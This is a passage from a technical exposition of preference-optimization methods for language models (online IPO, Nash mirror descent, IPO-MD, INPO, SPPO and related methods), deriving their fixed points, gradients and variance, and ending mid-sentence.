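The term "leave-one-out" fits the KL penalty exactly, because the penalty for y' is the baseline for the penalty for y. It doesn't quite fit the verdict, whose correct baseline is the constant 1/2. One comparison gives y a reward of I and y' a reward of 1 − I, so using the reward for y' as the baseline would give I − (1 − I) = 2I − 1, twice the correct term, I − 1/2. The usual argument that a baseline adds no bias fails here because 1 − I depends on y. Training on 2I − 1 would stop at the equilibrium for τ/2.

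A true leave-one-out baseline for preferences needs a third response y'' as a common opponent. Zhou and colleagues write a sampled IPO loss with such a baseline. Its target for h is the verdict on y against y'' minus the verdict on y' against y'', divided by τ. If all three responses come from the current policy, the expected gradient equals that of online IPO, but each update requires an extra response and a second comparison.

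The link between squared losses and policy gradients also extends to larger groups. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) starts from a loss on every pair in a group of responses and shows that one gradient step on it is a REINFORCE update with the group's average reward as the baseline. The derivation allows the responses to come from any policy. The loss penalizes divergence from the current policy, so the log-ratios are all zero at the first step and only the rewards remain. In online IPO, the reference policy stays fixed, so the log-ratios remain in the update.

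### The regression target for a 0/1 label

The identity requires the target (I − 1/2)/τ, which is 1/(2τ) when y wins and −1/(2τ) when y' wins. The table compares it with two earlier targets, I/τ from the derivation of offline IPO and I/(2τ) from equation 6 of the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues. Each row gives the factor that multiplies ∇h in an ascent step, leaving out the common 2/τ.

| Target for h | Factor if y wins | Factor if y' wins | Stops at the equilibrium for |
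|---|---|---|---|
| (I − 1/2)/τ | 1/2 − τh | −1/2 − τh | τ |
| I/τ | 1 − τh | −τh | τ |
| I/(2τ) | 1/2 − τh | −τh | 2τ |

Using I/τ as the target adds 1/2 to the factor, whichever response is preferred. Since ∇h averages to zero, this doesn't change the expected gradient, but the gradients on individual pairs no longer match REINFORCE. With the target I/(2τ), training in the two-response example would stop with A at 57% instead of 65%.

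It looks like a misprint, since the paper's loss for Nash Prox has I − 1/2. Nash Prox is a variant with an extra penalty for moving the policy away from a slowly updated copy of itself.

### Contrastive updates and their variance

Calandriello and colleagues call IPO contrastive because its gradient passes through both responses, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. Nash-MD-PG is non-contrastive. It updates the probability of y and uses y' only as an opponent. To compare the noise in the two kinds of update, Calandriello and colleagues define

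f = p(y≻y') − 1/2 − τh

and two estimates of the self-play gradient:

non-contrastive: f ∇log π(y),
contrastive: ½ f (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')).

Both have mean g. Call the non-contrastive estimate X, and let X' = −f ∇log π(y'). Because f changes sign when the responses trade places, X' is just X computed with y and y' exchanged. The two have the same mean and the same variance, and the contrastive estimate is their average. Adding variances and covariances over all parameters,

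Var(contrastive) = ½ [Var(X) + Cov(X, X')].

Writing out the covariance gives

Cov(X, X') = −E[f² ∇log π(y)·∇log π(y')] − ‖g‖².

This leads to the sufficient condition in their Proposition D.1:

E[f² ∇log π(y)·∇log π(y')] ≥ 0.

If the condition holds, the covariance cannot be positive, and the contrastive estimate has at most half the variance of the non-contrastive one. The proposition's weaker conclusion, that the variance is no larger, is true even without the condition, because the covariance of two quantities with equal variance cannot exceed that variance.

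The condition is hard to meet when each response has its own logit and the policy is uniform over n responses. The scores of two different responses then have a dot product of −1/n, and f is zero for identical responses, so the condition fails unless f is zero for every pair. The contrastive estimate still has at most n/(2(n − 1)) times the variance of the non-contrastive one. This bound doesn't guarantee a reduction for two responses, but it guarantees a reduction of at least a quarter for three and close to half for many. In the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8, the variance at the uniform equilibrium is 0.03 for the contrastive estimate and 0.04 for the non-contrastive one. In a neural network, the dot products depend on how responses share parameters, and Calandriello and colleagues note that the effect on variance depends on both the policy's representation and the preference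 model.

With two responses, the condition also fails when the policy is not uniform, but the contrastive estimate still has lower variance. The table gives the variances for the 80–20 policy at τ = 0.5, first with the exact preference probability in f, then with a single verdict I in its place.

| Estimate | Preference probability | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Non-contrastive | 0.013 | 0.043 |
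| Contrastive | 0.008 | 0.021 |

The contrastive update has a greater advantage when each pair gets a single verdict, because some pairs contain the same response twice. When both responses are A, the verdict is a coin toss. The non-contrastive update still raises or lowers the probability of A based on that verdict, while in the contrastive update the two scores cancel. Using the preference probability instead of a verdict, as the online IPO implementation does, removes all of the verdict noise.

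The non-contrastive estimate in this comparison differs slightly from Nash-MD-PG because it subtracts the penalty for y' as a baseline, whereas Munos and colleagues' update includes only the penalty for y. The contrastive estimate also requires more computation per pair, because it backpropagates through both responses.

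## Nash mirror descent, IPO-MD and sampling mixed with the reference policy

In online IPO and self-play, the opponent is the current policy. In the algorithm that Munos and colleagues designed for the regularized preference game, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture makes convergence easier to prove, but it also changes the policy at which training stops.

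### A mirror-descent step

Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient to each probability, which can make some probabilities negative. Mirror descent avoids this by using the KL divergence to limit the step. (Despite the name, it works equally well for maximizing.) Let π_t be the policy after t steps, and v(y) the gradient of its payoff with respect to π(y). The next policy maximizes

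η Σ_y π(y) v(y) − KL(π‖π_t),

where η is the step size. This is the RLHF problem with v(y) as the reward, π_t as the reference and 1/η as the regularization strength, so its solution has the same form:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η v(y)).

When the opponent is a frozen copy of π_t, the gradient v(y) is p(y≻π_t) − τ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. Substituting it gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η p(y≻π_t)).

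The KL penalty has turned into a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. For any mixing weight β, write this mixture as

m(y) = π(y)^(1−β) π_ref(y)^β / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-odds between two responses under m are a weighted average of their log-odds under π and π_ref. A mirror-descent step therefore moves the policy a fraction ητ of the way back to the reference, in log-odds, and then raises each response according to its win rate. Munos and colleagues call this method online mirror descent and regard online IPO as a deep-learning version of it.

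### Changing the opponent

Nash-MD makes one change. It measures the win rates against the mixture instead of the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η p(y≻m_t)), with β = ητ.

In the two-response example at τ = 0.5, setting η = 0.25 gives a mixing weight of 0.125. If the policy answers A 80% of the time, its log-odds are 1.39. Mixing with the uniform reference multiplies them by 0.875, which gives 1.21. The win rates differ by 0.3, so the improvement step adds 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which brings the log-odds to 1.29. The new policy answers A about 78% of the time, which is closer to the equilibrium rate of 65%.

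The reason for the new opponent lies in the convergence proof, which tracks the KL divergence from the equilibrium policy π* to the current policy. The improvement step starts from m_t, and it brings the policy closer to π*, apart from an error of order η², if π* earns at least as much as m_t against the chosen opponent, penalties included. When the opponent is m_t itself, this condition always holds. By symmetry m_t earns exactly 1/2 against itself, and π* earns at least 1/2 against every policy. If the opponent were π_t, m_t might earn more than π*, and the argument would break down. With the mixture as the opponent, Munos and colleagues obtain

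KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η².

Nash-MD also needs to store only two models, the current policy and the reference. Older methods such as fictitious play have the player compete against an average of all its past policies, which for a language model would mean keeping every checkpoint.

### Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD

The exact Nash-MD update needs the win rate of every possible response, so it is not practical for a language model. Nash-MD-PG replaces it with a policy gradient. For each prompt, it draws y from the current policy and y' from the mixture, then moves the parameters in the direction

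(p(y≻y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) ∇log π(y).

Here β can now be set independently of the step size. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy.

Calandriello and colleagues applied the same idea to IPO. Their IPO-MD keeps the online IPO loss but draws both responses from the mixture:

E[(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²], with y and y' drawn from sg[m].

IPO-MD is off-policy, meaning it trains the policy π on responses from a different distribution. Nash-MD-PG changes only the opponent, so the response whose probability it adjusts still comes from π.

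At β = 0 IPO-MD is online IPO, and at β = 1 it is offline IPO on data sampled from the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues point out that mixing with the data policy μ instead of π_ref would connect online IPO with offline IPO on any dataset. But this would require the probabilities μ assigns to responses, which are often unavailable, for instance when the data comes from people or several different models.

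### The common fixed point

To find where the two methods stop, let

u(y) = p(y≻m) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Averaged over both responses, the Nash-MD-PG update is the mean of u(y) ∇log π(y) under π. If each response has its own logit, the component for y is

π(y) [u(y) − E_π[u]],

where E_π denotes the average under π. All components are zero only if u(y) is the same for every response.

For IPO-MD, we can reuse the derivative of the IPO loss for a fixed data policy μ. With μ = m, it is

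−(4/τ) m(y) [u(y) − E_m[u]],

which again vanishes for every response only if u is constant. Both methods therefore stop when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻m)/τ).

The trained policy π is a best response to the mixture m. It is a best response to itself only if playing against π leads to the same differences in win rates as playing against m.

### The mixture is the equilibrium

Proposition 5.2 of Calandriello and colleagues identifies the game to which this fixed point belongs. Take the definition of m and substitute the fixed-point equation for π:

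m(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−β) exp((1−β) p(y≻m)/τ) π_ref(y)^β = π_ref(y) exp((1−β) p(y≻m)/τ).

This is the equation of the regularized equilibrium with τ/(1−β) in place of τ. So the mixture is the equilibrium policy for somewhat stronger regularization than was used in training. At β = 0.125, the regularization is 8/7 times as strong.

The proposition also helps show that there is exactly one fixed point for every β below 1. Each strength has only one equilibrium, so there is only one possible m, and the best-response formula then determines π. This fixed point exists because mixing the reference with the best response, at strength τ, to the equilibrium at τ/(1−β) gives back that equilibrium. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference, so the solution is the best response to it.

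In the two-response example with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.125, A's win rate against any opponent is 0.3 higher than the other response's. The trained policy's log-odds for A are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the mixture's are 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525. The mixture is the equilibrium of the game with τ = 0.5/0.875 ≈ 0.571, since 0.3/0.571 ≈ 0.525. The trained policy answers A about 65% of the time, and the mixture does so about 63% of the time.

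Even with mixing, the trained policy in this example is also the equilibrium at the original τ, because the opponent has no effect on the difference in win rates. With three or more responses, this is generally false. One counterexample is the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8 and a reference policy that answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. At τ = 0.1, the fixed points are as follows, with each cell listing the percentages for A, B and C.

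| Mixing weight β | Trained policy | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3, 25.8, 36.9 | 37.3, 25.8, 36.9 |
| 0.125 | 36.5, 24.9, 38.6 | 38.2, 25.0, 36.8 |
| 0.5 | 34.8, 19.5, 45.6 | 42.8, 22.6, 34.6 |
| 1 | 43.6, 10.3, 46.1 | 50, 25, 25 |

As β grows, the opponent answers A more often. C beats A, so the trained policy gives C more probability. At β = 0.125 the change is small but enough to put C ahead of A. (Calandriello and colleagues use a similar cycle to plot the paths of IPO-MD, but two of the three pairs in their printed table add up to 0.9 instead of 1.)

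In the abstract of their conference paper, Calandriello and colleagues describe the main result as an equivalence between IPO and Nash-MD. The equivalence is exact only at β = 0, where Nash-MD-PG reduces to self-play. For larger β, Nash-MD-PG has the same fixed point as IPO-MD at the same β and τ, which generally differs from that of online IPO.

Either method can still produce the equilibrium at strength τ if the policy is trained at strength τ(1−β) and the mixture, instead of the trained policy, is then used to answer prompts. For τ = 0.5 and β = 0.125, the training strength would be 0.4375. This approach requires running two models for every answer.

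### Why the Nash-MD step must shrink

Exact Nash-MD has the same fixed point when its step size is constant. Set π_{t+1} = π_t = π in the update and take logarithms. With c for the normalizing constant,

log π(y) = (1 − ητ) log π(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η p(y≻m) + c.

Subtracting (1 − ητ) log π(y) from both sides and dividing by ητ gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻m)/τ), with β = ητ.

A constant step size η therefore leaves a permanent error. At the fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium for strength τ/(1 − ητ) instead of τ, which lowers the inverse strength from 1/τ to 1/τ − η. Online mirror descent avoids this error because its opponent is π_t. Its fixed point is the regularized equilibrium for every η, although it may not reach that point if the step is too large.

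The 2η² term in the bound of Munos and colleagues reflects the same error. With a constant step, the bound levels off at 2η/τ, which agrees with the leftover error of order η/τ that Zhou and colleagues list for Nash-MD. The actual error can be far smaller. In the three-response example, β = 0.125 at τ = 0.1 corresponds to η = 1.25, for which the bound allows a KL divergence of 25, but the divergence from the equilibrium policy to the fixed point is about 0.0006. For small steps at a given τ, the log-probabilities shift roughly in proportion to η, so the divergence falls with η², faster than the bound.

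In simulated games, Zhou and colleagues found that Nash-MD's error converged at a geometric rate to a nonzero value when the mixing weight was 0.125.

Munos and colleagues remove the error by setting η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), and Nash-MD then converges to the equilibrium at τ. With this schedule, the mixing weight is 2/(t + 2). It starts at 1, so the first step produces the best response to the reference policy, which is the same policy that offline IPO would find on data sampled from that policy. The weight falls to 0.125 by the fifteenth step and continues towards zero.

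In Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD, β is set separately from the learning rate, and the fixed point depends only on β and τ. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not move the fixed point. β itself would have to decrease during training, which Munos and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Correcting the IPO-MD gradient

Proposition 5.1 in Calandriello et al. compares the gradients of Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD away from the fixed point. It gives the Nash-MD-PG gradient as the average of u(y) ∇log π(y) over responses from π, and the IPO-MD gradient as 2/τ times the average of the same vector over responses from m. (Both have a minus sign in the paper, which writes them as gradients of losses.) The Nash-MD-PG formula is correct, but the IPO-MD formula is missing a term when β is above zero.

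The proof in the preprint relies on the mean of ∇log π(y) under m being zero. The justification offered is that the mixture's own score, ∇log m(y), averages to zero under m and is equal to (1−β) ∇log π(y). But the mixture has a normalizing constant that also depends on the policy:

log m(y) = (1−β) log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) − log Z.

Taking gradients and averaging under m therefore gives

E_m[∇log π(y)] = ∇log Z/(1−β),

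which is not zero in general. When each response has its own logit, the component of this average for response y is m(y) − π(y). It vanishes for all responses only if the mixture and the policy are identical, which requires β = 0 or π = π_ref.

The correct gradient follows from the expansion of the IPO loss used earlier for online IPO. The gradient of the loss is

2E[h ∇h] − (2/τ) E[(p(y≻y') − 1/2) ∇h],

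now with y and y' drawn independently from m. For two independent draws, the expected product of two differences is twice a covariance. Since h is the difference of the log-ratios a(y) and a(y'), and ∇h is the difference of the scores,

E[h ∇h] = 2Cov_m(a(y), ∇log π(y)).

By the same exchange of y and y' as before, the expectation in the preference term is 2Cov_m(p(y≻m), ∇log π(y)). Putting the two terms together, the IPO-MD gradient is

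−(4/τ) Cov_m(u(y), ∇log π(y)).

(The factor is 4/τ instead of 2/τ for the same reason as before.) Written out, the covariance is

E_m[u(y) ∇log π(y)] − E_m[u(y)] E_m[∇log π(y)].

Proposition 5.1 contains only the first of these terms.

The covariance form preserves the fixed point because u(y) is constant there, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, even when a neural network ties the probabilities of different responses together. The uncorrected formula contradicts the fixed point that the same paper derives. When u(y) = c for every response, the formula's average is c E_m[∇log π(y)], which is usually not zero. In the two-response example at β = 0.125, training with that formula would stop at log-odds of about 0.54 instead of 0.6. The proof subtracts 1/2 from the win rate, although the statement of the proposition does not. With that subtraction, training would stop at 0.602,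 which is still slightly off.

The mistake doesn't affect IPO-MD itself, because training differentiates the loss directly. It would affect a policy-gradient version based on the formula, which would sample single responses from the mixture and weight their score functions by u. That version must subtract the average of u as a baseline, which here changes the expected update as well as its noise. The pairwise loss subtracts this baseline automatically.

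Since ∇log π(y) does average to zero under π, the Nash-MD-PG update is also a covariance, Cov_π(u(y), ∇log π(y)). The methods therefore differ, apart from the factor 4/τ, only in the distribution under which they take the covariance. That can change the direction of the update. In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose the current policy is uniform. The two updates to the logits of A, B and C, without the factor 4/τ, are

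| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 |
| IPO-MD | 0.017 | −0.027 | 0.010 |

Nash-MD-PG raises C the most, while IPO-MD raises A the most because the reference policy produces A more often.

IPO-MD also gives more weight to responses that have become very unlikely under the policy. If a response has become 1,000 times less probable under π than under π_ref, then at β = 0.125 the mixture multiplies its probability under π by 1,000^0.125, or about 2.4, before normalization. This partly offsets the weakness of online IPO noted earlier, that rare responses get almost no correction.

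### Separating the pairs from the opponent

IPO-MD uses the mixture both to generate training pairs and as the opponent in the loss's win rates. Only its use as the opponent moves the fixed point. The three-response IPO loss of Zhou and colleagues can separate the two uses, because it lets the pair y, y' and the common opponent y'' come from different distributions. As long as the pairs cover all responses, a policy with a separate logit for each response stops at the best response to the distribution of y''. One could therefore draw the pairs from the mixture and y'' from the current policy, which would give the wider coverage and keep the equilibrium at τ.

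The same loss connects IPO to Nash-MD. If the pairs are sampled uniformly from all responses and y'' comes from the mixture with β = ητ, then one gradient step of a suitable size changes the logits exactly as a Nash-MD step does. Uniform sampling is impractical for a language model because nearly all strings of text are gibberish. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues approximated it by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, choosing only among the ten most probable next tokens.

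### Sampling the mixture one token at a time

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a distribution for each token given those before it. Sampling exactly from the geometric mixture m would require its normalizing constant Z, a sum over all possible responses. An arithmetic mixture would be easy to sample by choosing one of the two models at random and letting it write the whole response. Munos and colleagues note that no such shortcut works for a geometric mixture.

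Munos and colleagues, and later Calandriello and colleagues, mix the models separately at each token. They average the next-token logits of the current policy and the reference policy, with weights 1−β and β, and sample from the resulting distribution. We write m̂ for the distribution this produces over complete responses.

It differs from m because each token's distribution has its own normalizing constant, which depends on the text so far. Under the exact mixture, the probability of a next token is proportional to

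π(token)^(1−β) π_ref(token)^β × W(token),

where W(token) is the sum of π^(1−β) π_ref^β over all ways of completing the response after that token. By Hölder's inequality W is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the two models agree completely about the rest. The exact mixture therefore steers away from tokens after which the models disagree. Sampling token by token leaves out W and so cannot look ahead.

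A two-token response shows how sampling token by token differs from sampling the exact mixture. Suppose both models choose X or Y with equal probability as the first token. After X, they agree on the second token. After Y, the current policy chooses one of two continuations with probability 0.9, and the reference chooses it with probability 0.1. Sampling token by token begins with Y 50% of the time. At β = 0.5, W is 0.6 for Y and 1 for X, so the exact mixture begins with Y 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% of the time. At β = 0.125, it begins with Y about 45% of the time.

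Small differences accumulate over a long response. If the normalizing constant is 0.99 at each of a response's 100 tokens, m̂ gives that response 1/0.99^100, or about 2.7, times the weight that m does, relative to a response on which the models agree throughout.

With token-level sampling, the fixed-point argument still holds with m̂ in place of m, since the IPO derivation allows any data policy that covers all responses. IPO-MD then stops at the best response to m̂. Proposition 5.2 no longer applies exactly, because its proof requires the opponent to be the sequence-level mixture of π and π_ref, and m̂ differs from that mixture unless responses are a single token long or the models' disagreements happen to cancel out. The opponent is therefore only approximately an equilibrium at τ/(1−β). Munos and colleagues leave the size of this discrepancy to future work. One way to measure it would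 be to generate many responses from the current policy and resample them with weights proportional to (π_ref(y)/π(y))^β, which approximates the exact mixture without computing Z. For long responses, a few samples could have most of the weight, so the estimate might need a very large number of samples. The problem disappears at β = 0, where the mixture is the current policy and the model can sample from it directly.

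## Which equilibrium the other self-play methods target

IPO-MD and Nash-MD with a constant step miss the regularized equilibrium because of their opponent, not their training pairs. Most later self-play methods can also be sorted by the opponent the policy plays against and the penalty applied to the policy. The IPO loss of Zhou and colleagues makes this easy because it separates the pairs from the opponent.

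### A loss with two distributions

Let ρ be the distribution of the pair (y, y') and μ the distribution of the opponent's responses. The loss is

L(π; ρ, μ) = E[(h(y, y') − [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ)²], with (y, y') drawn from ρ.

Offline IPO is the special case in which y and y' are independent draws from μ.

To differentiate the loss, give each response its own logit again and collect the logits in a vector θ, with θ_ref for the reference policy. Let P be the matrix with entries p(y≻y'), so that Pμ lists the win rates of all responses against μ. The normalizing constants cancel in h, and the quantity inside the square becomes e(y) − e(y'), where

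e = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/τ.

Write 1_y for the vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then eᵀΣ(ρ)e, with

Σ(ρ) = E[(1_y − 1_y')(1_y − 1_y')ᵀ].

With ρ and μ held fixed, its gradient is

2Σ(ρ)(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/τ).

The opponent μ appears only inside the bracket, where it sets the target. The pair distribution ρ appears only in Σ(ρ), which sets how strongly training corrects each error. For a single response y, the gradient is

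2 Σ_y' [ρ(y, y') + ρ(y', y)] (e(y) − e(y')).

If the gradient is zero, eᵀΣ(ρ)e is also zero. Since this is an average of squares, e(y) = e(y') for every pair that ρ can produce. If ρ can produce every pair, e is the same for all responses, so π is the best response to μ. If μ is the current policy with its gradient stopped, π is the best response to itself. The policy therefore stops at the regularized equilibrium, whatever positive probabilities ρ gives the pairs.

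The argument works without full support, as long as chains of pairs connect all the responses. In the three-response cycle, training could adjust the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), never adjust (A, C), and still stop at the equilibrium. Leaving out a pair changed the result of the Bradley–Terry fit described earlier, but it doesn't here, because raters still compare A with C whenever the opponent answers C.

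A different μ does change the result. If the opponent is always the reference policy, training stops at the same policy as IPO-MD with β = 1, whatever the probabilities in ρ.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* uses the same separation to study risk. It replaces an average in the loss with a measure that can give bad outcomes extra weight. Replacing the average over the opponent's responses changes the equilibrium, while replacing the average over pairs leaves each prompt's fixed point unchanged and affects only the path of training.

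If a neural network cannot make e constant, ρ also affects where training stops, because it determines which errors cost the most.

### Two methods called online IPO

Zhou and colleagues test two methods they call "Online IPO 1" and "Online IPO 2". Both use the current policy as the opponent. Online IPO 2 is the method of Calandriello and colleagues, which also draws the pairs from the current policy. Online IPO 1 draws the pairs uniformly from all n responses.

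The gradients for response y are

Online IPO 1: (4/n) [e(y) − ē], with ē the plain average of e,
Online IPO 2: 4π(y) [e(y) − E_π[e]].

A gradient step of size ητn/4 in Online IPO 1 gives, up to a constant added to every logit,

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)θ_t + ητ(θ_ref + Pπ_t/τ).

This is exactly a step of online mirror descent. Online IPO 2 has the same fixed point but takes different steps, because the factor π(y) shrinks the correction for rare responses. In the two-response example, the gradients are equal when the policy answers A half the time, but the gradient of Online IPO 2 is about 25 times smaller when the policy answers A 1% of the time.

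Online IPO 2 is much cheaper to run, because one verdict on two responses is enough and it doesn't need uniform samples.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* credits the loss with separate ρ and μ to Calandriello and colleagues, among others, but that group's loss samples everything from a single distribution.

### Methods that keep the penalty

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) is mirror descent with a practical way to compute each step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from the online mirror descent update, whose fixed point is the regularized equilibrium for any step size. (Their η is the inverse of the step size, so it appears as 1/η here.)

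In each round, INPO samples pairs from π_t, collects verdicts and minimizes

E[(log(π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)) − log(m_t(y⁺)/m_t(y⁻)) − η/2)²],

where m_t is the geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref with mixing weight ητ. This is the offline IPO loss with m_t as the reference policy, 1/η as the regularization strength and π_t as the source of the data. Its minimizer is therefore the mirror-descent step.

In Nash-MD, the opponent is the same mixture. INPO samples responses from π_t and only evaluates their probabilities under the mixture. The normalizing constant cancels between the two responses, so the loss uses the exact mixture without sampling from it. INPO therefore avoids both the shifted fixed point of Nash-MD and the errors of mixing token by token.

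INPO is also closely related to Online IPO 2. At the start of a round π equals π_t, and the quantity inside the square is

ητ h(y⁺, y⁻) − η/2 = ητ [h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2τ)].

The first gradient step of INPO on every pair is thus ητ times the online IPO step. INPO would be the method of Calandriello and colleagues with a rescaled learning rate if it took one gradient step per batch, and Online IPO 1 with exact gradients if it minimized the loss completely. Real training is somewhere in between. Zhou and colleagues left INPO out of their comparison because they consider it a minor modification of mirror descent.

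Their own method, extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), looks ahead before it moves. It takes a trial mirror-descent step from π_t to a policy π_{t+1/2}, goes back to π_t, and repeats the step against the trial policy:

π_{t+1/2}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η p(y≻π_t)),
π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η p(y≻π_{t+1/2})).

A fixed point of this pair of steps might seem to be a best response to the trial policy instead of to itself. To rule that out, suppose the full step returns to its starting point π, and call the trial policy π̂. Taking logarithms and subtracting the first line from the second gives

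log(π(y)/π̂(y)) = η [p(y≻π̂) − p(y≻π)] + c.

Multiplying both sides by π(y) − π̂(y) and summing over all responses turns the left side into the sum of the two KL divergences between π and π̂. The right side becomes zero, by the same cancellation used to prove that the regularized equilibrium is unique. So π̂ = π, and the policy is a fixed point of ordinary mirror descent. EGPO and INPO therefore have the same target, though EGPO needs two updates and two sets of opponent responses per iteration.

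### Methods that drop the penalty

Setting τ = 0 in the mirror-descent step removes the reference policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_t)).

This is the multiplicative weights update, also known as Hedge. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the basis for SPPO. SPPO targets the von Neumann winner, the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. In the two-response example, the log-odds of A rise by 0.3η every round without limit. With the penalty at τ = 0.5, they settle at 0.6.

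The starting policy π₁ still matters if training stops early. Multiplying T updates together gives

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(ηT p(y≻π̄_T)),

where π̄_T is the average of the first T policies. After T rounds, the policy is the best response to the average of its predecessors, with π₁ as the reference and 1/(ηT) as the regularization strength. Stopping early therefore acts as a KL penalty. In the two-response example it even gives the regularized equilibrium for τ = 1/(ηT). In general it doesn't, because the opponent is an average of old policies instead of the policy itself.

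SPPO approximates the update with a regression on single responses. For each sampled response, it fits log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to

η [p(y≻π_t) − 1/2].

The exact update would subtract the logarithm of the normalizing constant where SPPO subtracts η/2. This substitution doesn't change the fixed points, because the regression keeps π_t only if every response that π_t can produce has a win rate of 1/2. Away from a fixed point, it can change the update a lot. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments, so a response with a win rate of 0.65 gets a target increase of 150 in its log-probability. A policy that answers A half the time can raise the log-probability of A by at most 0.69. A long text's log-probability is often well below −150 and could rise by that much, but nothing makes the target probabilities sum to 1.

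Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) has the same full name as SPPO. Gokul Swamy and colleagues designed SPO for robotics and games, where an agent makes many decisions in a row. As Wu and colleagues point out, SPO reduces to the same multiplicative update when each response counts as one action. The two methods approximate the update differently, since SPO relies on standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

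Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Corby Rosset and colleagues, fits the same update with a cross-entropy loss. For each pair, its theoretical version uses σ(p(y≻π_t) − p(y'≻π_t)) as the target probability. Estimating these win rates takes a lot of computation, so the practical version keeps only pairs with a large margin and sets the target to 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, observe that the theoretical target can't get close to 1, because win rates differ by at most 1 and σ(1) is only 0.73.

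The practical version of DNO minimizes the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy, so it is iterative DPO. If it trained on every pair sampled from π_t, it would have the same fixed points as the multiplicative update, because its gradient at the start of each round is proportional to the self-play gradient without a penalty. But it selects pairs by their margin, so the fixed points are no longer guaranteed to be the same.

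Zhang and colleagues propose a faster unregularized method, optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO). It keeps an auxiliary policy π' and predicts that the next win rates will equal the last ones:

π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_{t−1})),
π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_t)).

Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives a single update,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η [2p(y≻π_t) − p(y≻π_{t−1})]).

The term in brackets is the current win rate plus its change since the previous round. When the policy stops changing, the current and previous win rates are equal, so ONPO has the same fixed points as SPPO. Like EGPO, ONPO uses a lookahead step, but it can compute both of its policies from one batch of comparisons.

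Zhang and colleagues argue that ONPO doesn't need an explicit penalty because each update already keeps the policy close to the previous one. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original model. In the two-response example, once the log-odds of A start rising by 0.3η per round, they keep rising at that rate indefinitely, just as in SPPO.

### Fixed points that are not equilibria

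Without a penalty, a policy can stop changing even if it is not an equilibrium. The multiplicative update multiplies each probability by a positive factor and rescales, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. A deterministic policy, which puts all its probability on one response, therefore never changes. In the two-response example, the policy that always answers B is a fixed point, even though raters prefer A 80% of the time.

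The multiplicative update leaves π unchanged exactly when all responses with positive probability under π have the same win rate against π. That win rate must be 1/2, because any policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2. For π to be a von Neumann winner, every response with zero probability must also have a win rate of at most 1/2 against π. A fixed point of the update is therefore an equilibrium of a smaller game that allows only the responses with positive probability under π.

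The three-response cycle has four such fixed points. One is the uniform policy, which is the equilibrium. The other three are the policies that always answer A, B or C, each of which loses 80% of the time to one of the other responses. No policy that mixes exactly two responses is a fixed point, because one of the two always has a win rate 0.3 higher than the other.

A softmax policy never assigns zero probability to a response, so it can in principle escape. If the policy answers A one time in a million and η = 1, the log-odds of A start at −13.8 and rise by 0.3 per round, so A becomes more probable than B after 47 rounds. This assumes exact updates, but SPPO trains on samples, and a policy that almost never answers A produces almost no data showing that raters prefer it. Comparing the policy's responses with those from another source, such as the reference policy, can reveal this problem.

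Regularization makes escape easier because the penalty raises a response's probability more strongly as the response becomes rarer. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the same policy escapes in only 17 rounds. No deterministic policy can be a best response in the regularized game, since giving a missing response a small enough probability reduces the penalty by more than it can lower the win rate.

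Taken literally, the mirror-descent formula leaves deterministic policies unchanged even with the penalty, because its factor π_t(y)^(1−ητ) is zero when π_t(y) is zero and ητ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues exclude these false solutions by considering only policies that give some probability to exactly the same responses as the reference. This restriction keeps the equilibrium of the regularized game, which gives every such response some probability. It would also remove the false fixed points of the unregularized update, but it could remove the real equilibrium too, because when one response beats all the others, the only von Neumann winner is a deterministic policy.

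### Reaching the unregularized equilibrium through regularized games

Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) uses the penalty in every round but aims for the equilibrium without it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, solve a regularized game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and solve the next game. If π_n is the equilibrium of game n, the next one satisfies

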